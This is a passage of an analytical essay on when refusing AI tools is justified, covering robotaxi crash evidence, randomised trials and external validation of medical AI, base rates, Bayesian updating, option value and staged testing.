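In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than people. Gizmodo's summary of the article stressed that much of the evidence came from Waymo itself. This objection was fair at the time, but the IIHS study weakened it in July. IIHS still relied on crash reports that the companies had filed and on mileage that Waymo had chosen to disclose.

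The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the study Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. It also notes that robotaxis often drive empty. A human-driven car always has someone inside who can be hurt, so an empty car can have a lower injury rate without crashing any less. This inflates the 81% figure but has much less effect on the 68% figure, which counts damage as well as injuries.

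Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* asks whether it is enough for robotaxis to beat the average driver, a group that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It notes that Waymo also uses a tougher benchmark, an imaginary driver who is always sober and attentive. That benchmark suits engineers improving the car, but a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know who would otherwise be driving, and for many passengers that is an Uber or taxi driver.

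In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York concluded that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of the city's for-hire vehicles (Nessen 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The analysis was already weak because it relied on only three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 for-hire crashes in New York, so Waymo's true rate could have been anything from about a third of the for-hire rate to five times it. The researchers were still asking the right question. Waymo says that no public data allow a full comparison with professional drivers, so a city that licenses taxis could help by publishing better records.

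Philip Koopman, a retired Carnegie Mellon professor who studies self-driving cars, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need about a billion miles before anyone could judge its effect on deaths. The arithmetic supports him. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, too few to detect a reduction reliably. But Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, and its cars had about three. A city that rejects the service because its effect on deaths is uncertain has to explain why that uncertainty outweighs the difference in serious crashes.

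A city might object that rare failures could be very bad, or that every car in a driverless fleet shares the same faults. When a flood swept one of Waymo's cars off course in San Antonio, the company suspended its service there. A city can ask for the power to order such a suspension itself, which is easier to justify than keeping the cars out.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did justify its critics. In 2023 San Francisco officials opposed letting Cruise and Waymo expand, partly because cars that stalled or drove erratically had got in the way of fire crews. State regulators approved the expansion in August. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting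 safety information. Cruise then withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

San Francisco's caution was warranted whatever happened that October, because it rested on incidents that the fire department had recorded. Cruise also shows why a city should judge companies one at a time. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, but could not work out a crash rate because Cruise's mileage was not available. A city has good reason to refuse a company that won't disclose its mileage, but that reason doesn't apply to Waymo, which does disclose it.

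Three years later, resistance to Waymo is strongest in places where it doesn't yet operate. In New York, according to The New Republic, Mayor Zohran Mamdani let the company's testing permit expire and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow services elsewhere in the state. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the blockage to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions. Waymo was operating in ten other American cities at the time. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, drivers' unions spoke against the service at a council committee in October 2026, citing safety and the local economy (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

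Minneapolis considered requiring a human monitor in the driver's seat of autonomous vehicles. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that supporters cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers. The mayor vetoed the rule, and the city council failed to override him on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The rule's supporters intend to try again.

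The jobs argument doesn't depend on crash rates. Drivers stand to lose their livelihoods, and a council may decide to protect them, as long as it admits it is doing so and takes into account the passengers and pedestrians who might be hurt as a result. When a union presents the same interest as a worry about safety, its claim deserves less weight, as it would from any interested party.

Minneapolis does have a sound safety objection, because Waymo's own account of its data shows that the figures come from cities with no appreciable snowfall. A model tested in Phoenix and Los Angeles has had no external validation on ice, so the council could reasonably ask for a winter of supervised driving before allowing empty cars. Requiring a permanent human monitor is harder to defend. IIHS warns that people who supervise partly automated cars lose attention because the work is monotonous, so the monitor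 might add less safety than the council expects. *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* (Pofahl, 2026) reports that neighboring St. Paul chose to study the cars first.

A city that refused driverless taxis in 2021 for lack of independent evidence was justified, but later evidence has answered that objection for ordinary streets in warm cities. New York's resistance is harder to excuse. Its streets and winters differ from those in Waymo's data, which was a reason to test the cars there. The city had allowed a pilot of eight cars with a human behind the wheel and no passengers, and Nessen found no reported crashes in it. The mayor then let the permit lapse, ending the local test that could have shown whether the safety objection was right.

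## What base rates suggest

Doubts about breast screening software and driverless taxis held up less well than doubts about Watson for Oncology, but a few well-known cases cannot show how often sceptics are right. A reviewer needs a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a group of similar cases (the *reference class*), before considering the details of the case at hand. Ideally, the reference class would contain several hundred refusals of AI tools, with the date of each, the institution's stated reasons and what later became of the tool.

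Nobody appears to have compiled such a list, and it would be hard to compile. Hospitals seldom announce that they have decided not to buy a tool. A tool that a hospital declines also produces no results there, just as the applicants mortgage underwriters turned away left no repayment records.

The reviewer has to rely on indirect rates, such as how often AI tools succeed in trials, perform as well as their makers claim or stay on the market without a recall. These rates help predict whether a refusal will prove right, but they can't show whether it was warranted, which depends on the institution's reasons. Nearly all these rates come from health care, because courts, lenders and benefit agencies seldom test their software in randomised trials.

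### AI tools in randomised trials

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent count, covers 54 randomised trials of AI with real patients or clinicians. The AI group did better on the trial's main measure in 40 of them (74%). There was no difference in nine trials, results were mixed in four, and the AI group did worse in one.

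A sceptic who predicted that every one of these tools would disappoint would have been wrong about three times in four. Thirteen of the 14 disappointing trials found little or no benefit, or a benefit on only some measures. The other found that two symptom checkers for rheumatic disease agreed with doctors' diagnoses in only 58% and 52% of cases. The trials therefore support "it won't make much difference" more often than "it will do harm". But half of them followed people for about 12 weeks or less, which is too short for some harms to appear.

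Poor research explains only part of the success rate. Ceccarelli and colleagues judged 16 trials to be at low risk of bias, 26 to raise some concerns and 12 to be at high risk. Matching those judgements to the results shows that at least 12 of the 16 low-risk trials were positive, compared with 11 of the 12 high-risk trials. The weaker trials may therefore overstate AI's benefits a little.

The definition of success is a bigger problem. One trial counts as positive because people liked an AI exercise app slightly more than an ordinary one, and another because older adults took part more often in morning routines that a voice assistant had tailored to them. Twelve trials compared the AI with a waiting list or no treatment, which is little help to a hospital that already provides the service. Some successes, though, count as neutral. In one American trial, 31.7% of people at risk of diabetes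 reached their health targets with an AI coach and 31.9% with a human one, which would be a good result for a clinic that can't hire enough coaches.

In several of the neutral trials, staff ignored the tool. Danish emergency dispatchers often disregarded software that listened for signs of cardiac arrest, and the alerts did not clearly change how many arrests they recognised. Ceccarelli and colleagues found that tools built into staff's existing work did better than those that interrupted them or gave them another score to read.

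Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found a similar success rate in heart and stroke care, where 22 of 31 trials (71%) favoured AI, but they judged only seven to be at low risk of bias. Most of the trials measured a step in care, such as how quickly a doctor read a scan, rather than what happened to the patient. AI saved time in all six trials that measured it. The three trials that measured death, new strokes and heart attacks, or the return of an irregular heartbeat also favoured AI. Of the other 22 trials, 13 (59%) favoured AI.

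One of the three trials with serious outcomes took place in Taiwan, where software read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. All three trials succeeded, which is strong evidence for those tools but weak evidence about AI in general, because researchers tend to run large survival trials only for tools that have already done well in smaller studies. Ceccarelli and colleagues also included the Taiwanese trial, so the two reviews' estimates aren't fully independent.

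The evidence is less favourable in general practice. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, reviewed ten studies of AI that advised clinicians during routine care, with mixed results. Software that read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A program that searched medical records for signs of dementia increased diagnoses only when clinics also gave patients a questionnaire. Only two trials measured outcomes that patients would notice, such as pain or asthma attacks. Neither showed a benefit, and one measure of physical function favoured usual care.

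### The AI stethoscope

The largest of the trials that found no effect covered 1.55 million people registered with British general practices. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 96 practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms check the recording for a weak heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke) and faulty valves.

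After a year, practices that received the stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The result is consistent with anything from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more.

The main reason is that doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope. They recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, fewer than one for every 50. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use fell over time in some practices because the device added steps to appointments and connected poorly to their record systems.

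The researchers also compared patients whom doctors had examined with the device and similar patients from the other practices. Doctors diagnosed heart failure 2.3 times as often in the examined patients, atrial fibrillation 3.5 times as often and valve disease 1.9 times as often. But this comparison was not randomized, because the trial's protocol, also called *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians use the device at their own discretion. A doctor is more likely to use it when she already suspects heart trouble, and such patients will get more diagnoses with or without it. The researchers tried to match the two groups on known differences, but they could not match them on doctors' suspicions.

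Doubling diagnoses among the people examined would have raised the practices' total by less than 2% if those people were at average risk, and by about 9% if they were at five times the average risk. The trial's main result rules out the larger increase but not the smaller one. Doctors probably examined higher-risk patients, so the device itself is unlikely to have doubled detection, and some of the apparent benefit probably came from the choice of patients.

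The favourable comparison reached the public first, as Thomas Lumley, a statistician at the University of Auckland, describes in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). In August 2025 the BBC and the Guardian reported on a conference presentation comparing examined with unexamined patients. The trial had already finished, but its main result appeared only with the full paper, months later. Lumley credits the researchers and the *Lancet* with putting the randomised comparison first in the paper, but he gives no such credit to the journal's press headline, which said that the stethoscopes "show promise". The manufacturer's press release, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), announced increased detection when doctors use the device.

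A practice that declined the stethoscope in September 2025 might have looked stubborn, since newspapers had just reported that it doubled diagnoses. The main result bore out the refusal if the practice had objected that its doctors would never find time to use it. The result is much weaker evidence on whether the algorithms could recognise heart failure, because so few patients were examined with the device.

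### Tools checked outside trials

Hospitals use many AI tools that nobody has tested in a randomised trial. For these, the available rate is often how closely a tool matches its maker's figures when outsiders test it. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled 22 studies of prediction models from Epic, the maker of the sepsis model that did poorly at Michigan. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients. This table compares AUROCs:

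| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range across outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden decline on a ward** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| **Sepsis (first version)** | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| **Unplanned return to hospital** | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| **Death within about a year** | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| **Missed appointments** | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

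All five averages fall below Epic's figures, and none exceeds 0.79. The shortfall ranges from 0.01 to about 0.15, with a mean of about 0.09. A committee that has only Epic's figure for one of its models could subtract that mean as a rough discount. Two other models, each with a single outside study, scored higher. One predicts whether an emergency patient will need a bed (0.84), and the other predicts death in intensive care (0.89, against Epic's 0.90).

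The ranges are wide because the hospitals and patients differed. The lowest score for predicting a return to hospital came from patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. At one hospital in North Carolina, the model scored higher than Epic's own figure. The true averages could be lower than those in the table, since hospitals may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. It also pointed out that outsiders had since tested the current sepsis model at four health systems and that its own guidance already advises local testing. The reply is fair for sepsis, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found the second version more accurate than the first. But customers who bought the first-generation models had only Epic's figures for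 them, and a sceptic who discounted those figures would usually have been right.

A low AUROC doesn't by itself justify a refusal. Patel and colleagues compared the models with Epic's claims rather than with what staff would do without the models. A clinic that now guesses who will miss an appointment might benefit from a model that scores 0.62, because a wrong guess does little harm. A model that scores 0.79 at predicting sudden decline could still do worse than an experienced nurse.

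Models for COVID-19 did much worse. Researchers built hundreds of them in the first year of the pandemic to diagnose the disease or predict who would become severely ill. By the third update of their *BMJ* review, Laure Wynants and colleagues had assessed 232 models. They judged nearly all to be at high risk of bias and only two promising enough to test further. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers on models that read chest X-rays and scans, and found none of the models fit for clinical use. Researchers had worked in a hurry with whatever data they could find. Most of these models were academic exercises that no hospital could have bought, so their record is a poor guide to a product developed over years, but a fair guide to a model built in a few weeks for a new problem.

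Recalls give the base rate most favorable to AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared for sale (6.3%) had been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%). About 19 in 20 devices had not been recalled, though some had been on sale for only a short time.

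A recall requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to the device. A low recall rate is therefore evidence that obvious faults, such as wrong measurements or software that stops working, are rare, but it provides little evidence about whether the devices help anyone.

The recall figures are more useful for comparing devices with each other. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Their full statistical model also linked the lack of a study to recalls, but with less certainty. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty. A committee that declines a device because its maker has reported no clinical study is therefore relying on a factor associated with later recalls. In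 Lee's data, 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for comparable devices of all kinds, so a hospital that waits a year avoids many of them.

### New treatments and established ones

Ong and colleagues found only three trials of AI published before 2021, so a hospital considering Watson for Oncology in 2017 had almost no AI trials to draw on. It could have used the much older record of new treatments in general.

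The Cochrane review *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues, covers 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. To avoid counting only the trials that researchers chose to publish, the team used consecutive trials registered at or before their start. Slightly more than half of the new treatments beat the established ones, but few did so by much. On average, new treatments reduced the risk of death by about 5%. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

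The rate has stayed stable because doctors may ethically assign patients at random only when they don't know which treatment is better. If new treatments nearly always won, doctors wouldn't have that uncertainty, and the trials would be hard to justify. A rate near one half therefore reflects how researchers choose what to test, and it applies best to a tool about which informed people disagree. It may not apply to commercial products, since the review left out trials that companies paid for.

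Established practices also sometimes fail when tested. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for medical reversals, which are practices already in use that a trial finds no better than a lesser or earlier practice. Of 3,017 trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and the researchers classed 396 of those (24%) as reversals. For example, national guidelines recommended tight thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Problems such as skin damage were about four times as common among those who wore them.

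The share is lower in cancer care, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%). Researchers mostly test the practices they doubt, so these figures don't mean that 24% or 13% of everything doctors do is useless. Still, the record doesn't support a committee's assumption that current practice is proven because everyone follows it.

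Some of the reversals also give reason to be wary of enthusiasm for devices. Activity trackers were already popular by 2016, when a trial found that people on a weight-loss programme who wore one lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who recorded their own activity on a website lost 5.9 kg.

### Which cases get counted

These rates cover only tools that somebody chose to test, report or recall. Makers seldom pay for a trial of a tool that failed in their own laboratory, and journals and companies may then publish good results more readily than bad ones.

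An invented example shows how much selection can raise a success rate. Suppose companies develop 400 tools, of which 120 (30%) work. They drop some after early tests, and 108 of the working tools and 70 of the others reach a trial, so 61% of the tools in trials work. If every trial gives the right answer, but researchers publish all the successes and only half of the failures, readers will see 108 successes and 35 failures, a success rate of 76%. That is close to the 74% that Ceccarelli and colleagues found, although only 30% of the original tools worked. The real proportions are unknown, and the true rate for AI could be much higher than 30%. But a rate of 74% among published trials doesn't mean that three quarters of the tools a salesperson might offer would work.

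The same effect appears in real data on cancer drugs. In the trials the FDA relied on to approve new cancer drugs, patients on the new drug had a 23% lower risk of death on average, according to *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*. In Djulbegovic's consecutive trials, which included the failures, the reduction was 5%. Drugs that fail don't get approved, so their trials are missing from the first set. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets also differ in their diseases and dates.

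News coverage is biased in the opposite direction, toward failures. Watson for Oncology and Michigan's fraud software led to investigations, lawsuits and headlines, while a program that reliably sorts referral letters attracts none. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tools work, and reporters cover one in ten failures but only one in 50 successes. They would cover 20 failures and 16 successes, so most stories would be about failures even though most tools worked. A committee member who has learned about AI mainly from the news may sincerely believe that it usually fails. The stethoscope is an exception because favorable reports of it came out first.

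Refused tools are also a selected group, and this matters most for the rate the reviewer wants. If committees have any skill, they refuse bad tools more often than good ones. Imagine that 60 of 100 tools work and that committees refuse 18 of those 60 and 28 of the other 40. Then 28 of the 46 refusals, or 61%, would prove correct, although only 40% of all the tools fail. If committees refused at random, the figure would be 40%. A reviewer who applies the general failure rate of AI tools to a refusal therefore assumes that the committee could not tell good tools from bad. That is reasonable for a committee that refuses everything, because a blanket refusal ignores the differences between tools.

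### Choosing the reference class

The triage tool from the earlier examples belongs to several reference classes at once. They give very different answers:

| Reference class | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI devices cleared by the FDA** | No recall so far | 94–95% |
| **AI in randomised health care trials** | Better on the trial's main measure | 74% |
| **AI in heart and stroke trials** | Better on the trial's main measure | 71% |
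| **New treatments in publicly funded trials** | Better than the established treatment | Just over half |
| **Epic models for which Epic gave a range** | Outside average consistent with Epic's range | 1 of 4 |
| **AI advice in general practice** | Better on outcomes patients notice | 0 of 2 |

The top row supports a salesperson's case and the bottom row a sceptic's, largely because the rows count different events. Avoiding a recall is much easier than making patients healthier, so the two rates don't contradict each other. The reviewer should pick the class that counts the event at issue in the committee's objection. If the committee doubts the maker's accuracy figures, Epic's record is relevant, although it covers only one company. If it doubts that patients will benefit, no class in the table has enough trials to give a reliable rate.

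The class should also match the tool's stage of development. The rate for tools in published trials suits a tool that has just finished a trial, but it is too optimistic for one that nobody outside the company has tested. The class should match how staff will use the tool, too. The triage tool would show a nurse a suggestion on her screen, much like the alerts and scores that staff in several trials ignored. In one trial with 5,071 surgical patients, clinicians who saw a computer's risk estimates predicted deaths after surgery no better than those who did not (AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78).

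Narrowing the reference class makes its members more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and someone who already knows the results can keep narrowing until the rate suits their argument. The surgical trial is a convenient example for a sceptic. To guard against this, the reviewer can write down the class before looking up the rate. The reviewer can also ask the committee and the maker to each propose a class, then see how much the answer changes.

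Reviewers can combine the rate for a broad class with the rate for a narrow one. Suppose that only three trials have tested tools much like the triage tool, and one was positive. The narrow rate is 33%, but it rests on very few trials. The reviewer could count the broad rate of 74% as ten more trials with 7.4 successes, which gives a combined rate of (7.4 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3), or 65%. With 30 close trials and ten successes, the same method would give (7.4 + 10) ÷ (10 + 30), or 44%, because the closer evidence outweighs the broad rate. The number ten reflects a judgement about how similar the broad class is to the triage tool. A reviewer who thinks the tool has little in common with chatbots and colonoscopy software should use a smaller number.

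Base rates also go out of date. Only one of the 31 trials in heart and stroke care tested a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The rates mostly describe older, narrower tools, so they may understate how well a system released this year will perform. They may also overstate it, because the newest systems take on wider tasks than reading a scan. A reviewer judging a past refusal should use only the rates the committee could have known at the time.

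### Updating the estimate

A base rate is a starting estimate that should be revised with evidence about the particular tool. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much to revise a probability given new evidence. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a tool works, meaning it would do better than current practice at the hospital in question. The maker then presents a favourable study. Because the maker chooses the patients, the measure and whether to publish, suppose it produces such a study for 90% of tools that work and 50% of tools that don't. An independent team then tests the tool. This test is harder to pass by luck, so suppose 80% of working tools pass and 10% of the others do.

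The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary tools:

| | Tools that work | Tools that don't | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| **Favourable study from the maker** | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| **Then a failed independent check** | 90 | 225 | 29% |
| **Then a passed independent check** | 360 | 25 | 94% |

The maker's favourable study raises the probability that the tool works only from 50% to 64%, because half of the useless tools also have a favourable study. The independent check then moves the estimate much further, to 94% if the tool passes or 29% if it fails. A failed check doesn't rule the tool out, because one in five working tools fails it.

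An institution can therefore reasonably refuse the tool when only the maker's study is available, even though the tool has a 64% chance of working. If it still refuses after the tool passes a check, it needs another reason, such as cost or a harm the check did not measure.

The starting point still matters. This table repeats the calculation from the 30% in the invented example of survivors, from even odds, and from the 74% success rate in published trials:

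| Starting probability | After the maker's study | Then a failed check | Then a passed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 44% | 15% | 86% |
| **50%** | 64% | 29% | 94% |
| **74%** | 84% | 53% | 98% |

After a passed check, an optimist puts the chance that the tool works at 98% and a pessimist puts it at 86%. Their estimates are much further apart after a failed check, when the optimist still thinks the tool slightly more likely to work than not and the pessimist puts the chance at about one in seven. If the committee and the maker disagree after a failed check, they may therefore be disagreeing about the base rate rather than the check itself, and they should compare their reference classes.

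The other inputs deserve as much scrutiny as the starting point. An IBM executive admitted that the company's agreement studies of Watson for Oncology were unlikely to produce an unfavourable result. If useless tools pass a maker's study as often as working ones do, a pass provides no information and the estimate stays at 50%. From there, a failed check would lower it to 18%, and a passed one would raise it to 89%.

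A failed check should also count for less if it was done at a very different hospital. For example, the first Epic sepsis model's failure at Michigan was weaker evidence about how it would perform at a hospital with fewer very ill patients. If the reviewer thinks that a working tool has a 40% chance of failing at the other hospital and a useless one has an 80% chance, the failed check lowers the estimated chance that the tool works from 64% to only 47%.

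Several checks count as separate evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. A second failure, if fully independent, would lower the estimate from 29% to 8%. But if the same team ran both tests on the same hospital's patients with the same definition of the illness, most of what caused the first failure would also cause the second, and the estimate should barely change. Testing the tool at a third hospital with a different mix of patients would give the committee more evidence than another paper from the first hospital.

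## Choosing between refusing, testing and adopting

Suppose a hospital committee has weighed the evidence and thinks the triage tool has a 64% chance of doing better than the hospital's nurses. That might justify adopting the tool if the hospital could switch it off next month, but not signing a ten-year contract under which the experienced triage nurses move to other jobs. The right choice depends on how hard it would be to undo and on whether the hospital could learn more before committing.

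### What waiting is worth

When a choice is hard to undo, keeping it open has *option value*. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher illustrated this with wild land that its owner could preserve or develop. If she preserves it this year, she can still develop it next year, but she can't undo development. If she expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, developing now has a disadvantage that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

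In an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected value of $600 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. By waiting, the firm loses a year's sales but avoids owning a factory that never earns back its cost.

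Waiting makes sense in this example because everyone will learn the price for free, but a hospital won't learn how well a triage tool works there just by waiting. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. They found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three devices and links to registered prospective trials for 2.5%, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). A hospital that declines one of these devices "until there is more evidence" will probably still be waiting for that evidence in five years.

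Waiting therefore has option value only if somebody, whether the hospital itself or a larger neighbour, is gathering the information.

### A five-year example

Suppose the triage tool brings a benefit of 100 units a year if it works and does 150 units of harm a year if it doesn't, compared with current practice. A one-year test costs 20 units and settles for certain whether the tool works. The hospital plans for five years and has four choices:

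- refuse the tool, which is worth 0 because nothing changes
- adopt it on a contract that the hospital can't leave
- test it for a year without using it on patients, then adopt it for four years if it works
- adopt it now, spend the 20 units on monitoring during the first year, and withdraw it if it doesn't work

If the tool has a 60% chance of working, a year's use has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0, so five locked-in years are also worth 0. Testing first costs 20 and gives a 60% chance of four good years, so it is worth 0.6 × 400 − 20 = 220. Monitored adoption has an expected value of 0 in the first year and then the same 60% chance of four good years, so it is also worth 220 after the cost of monitoring.

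| Chance that the tool works | Refuse | Adopt, locked in | Test first | Adopt and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0 | −375 | 100 | 25 |
| **60%** | 0 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| **80%** | 0 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| **90%** | 0 | 375 | 340 | 415 |

If the tool has a 60% chance of working, refusing it and signing the contract are worth the same, and a committee that considers only those two will miss two options worth 220 each. Locked-in adoption beats testing first only if the tool has more than about an 86% chance of working, because a year's delay then loses more than testing saves by reducing the risk.

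Testing first and monitored adoption both have an expected value of 220, but their risks differ. A hospital that tests first can lose at most the 20 units, while one that adopts and monitors has a 40% chance of losing 170, of which patients bear 150. A hospital could sensibly prefer to test first even when monitored adoption has a slightly higher expected value.

The example's least realistic assumption is the perfect test. Suppose instead that the test passes 80% of tools that work and 10% of those that don't, like the independent check in the updating calculation. At a 60% chance, testing first is then worth 148. The imperfect test also changes which choice has the highest expected value:

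| Best choice | With a perfect test | With the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | Below 5% | Below 21% |
| **Test first** | 5–60% | 21–60% |
| **Adopt and monitor** | 60–97% | 60–84% |
| **Adopt without monitoring** | Above 97% | Above 84% |

A less informative test is worth less to a hospital, so both refusing and adopting AI outright become more attractive. But testing or monitoring is still the best choice in a wide range of cases.

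The example also assumes that the hospital withdraws a failed tool immediately and at no cost. Hospitals tend to leave installed tools running, as many did with the first Epic sepsis model. If the tool has a 60% chance of working, each year of delay in removing a failed tool lowers the expected value of monitored adoption by 0.4 × 150 = 60 units, so a three-year delay cuts it from 220 to 40. A committee that has never withdrawn any software should give less weight to its promise to withdraw this tool.

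Adding up units treats benefits and harms as if they fell on the same people. In Michigan, the money the unemployment agency saved did not make up for the harm to people falsely accused of fraud. The example also assumes that the tool stays the same for five years, although a new version can make last year's test out of date. A committee should use its own numbers and check whether the best choice changes when it varies the ones it is least sure of.

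### Four ways to test

Institutions can test a tool in four steps, each exposing more people to it than the last. They can run it silently, release it to a small group of staff, introduce it to departments in random order, and monitor it once everyone is using it.

**Silent running** is the safest way to test a tool. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, reviewed 75 studies of silent trials and found no formal guidelines for them. Researchers differed widely in how they ran the trials and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). So if a hospital is told that a tool "passed a silent trial", it needs to see what the trial measured.

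A silent trial can measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, recommends checking whether the data the model needs are available, whether its risk estimates match what happens, how well it works for different groups of patients, and how often patients fall outside the group it was built for. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team hid an AI system's findings from radiologists and reviewed those findings afterwards. The results helped the team choose the system's settings. Because the test could not affect patients, hospital managers could approve it as a service evaluation.

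The reliability of a silent trial depends on how well the hospital can find out the right answer. *The silent trial* describes a model that checks kidney ultrasound scans for blockages. The researchers counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery, but surgery also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. Similarly, a lender that runs a credit model silently never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

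Silent running also cannot show what staff will do with the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running cannot establish whether AI reduces pathologists' workload. The AI stethoscope in the British trial might have passed a silent test of its algorithms, and doctors would still have left it unused.

**Limited release** addresses that problem. One team sees the tool's output and may act on it. Within weeks the hospital can learn whether nurses look at the suggestions, how often they overrule them, how long this takes, and whether wrong suggestions lead them into errors they would otherwise have avoided. One team treats too few patients to show whether the tool improves patients' outcomes. The team has also probably volunteered, so the rest of the hospital may be less enthusiastic. Including a team that doubts the tool would give a fairer picture, and its complaints will probably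 be more specific.

**Randomised roll-out** can show whether patients do better with the tool. The hospital group introduces it to wards or clinics in random order and compares those that have it with those still waiting. Trainers can't visit every ward in the same week anyway, so randomising the order adds little to the cost. It also prevents the keenest or best-staffed wards from going first and making the tool look better than it is.

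The number of patients in a trial can overstate how much evidence it provides, because patients in the same clinic share staff and habits and so tend to have similar results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *ρ* measures how alike patients in a clinic are. With 20 clinics of 100 patients each and a *ρ* of 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients at the same clinics. Trials across many clinics are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials first to learn how a model behaves.

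**Monitoring with a stopping rule** continues for as long as the tool is in use. The hospital decides in advance what result would make it suspend the tool. Suppose about 100 adults a month need critical treatment and nurses without the tool give 34 of them too low an urgency. The hospital might suspend the tool after any month with 44 or more such misses. If the tool made no difference, chance would trigger the rule about once every three or four years. If the tool raised the average to 44 misses a month, the increase would trigger the rule in the first month about half the time and within four months about 95% of the time. A rise to 39 a month would typically take five or six months to trigger it.

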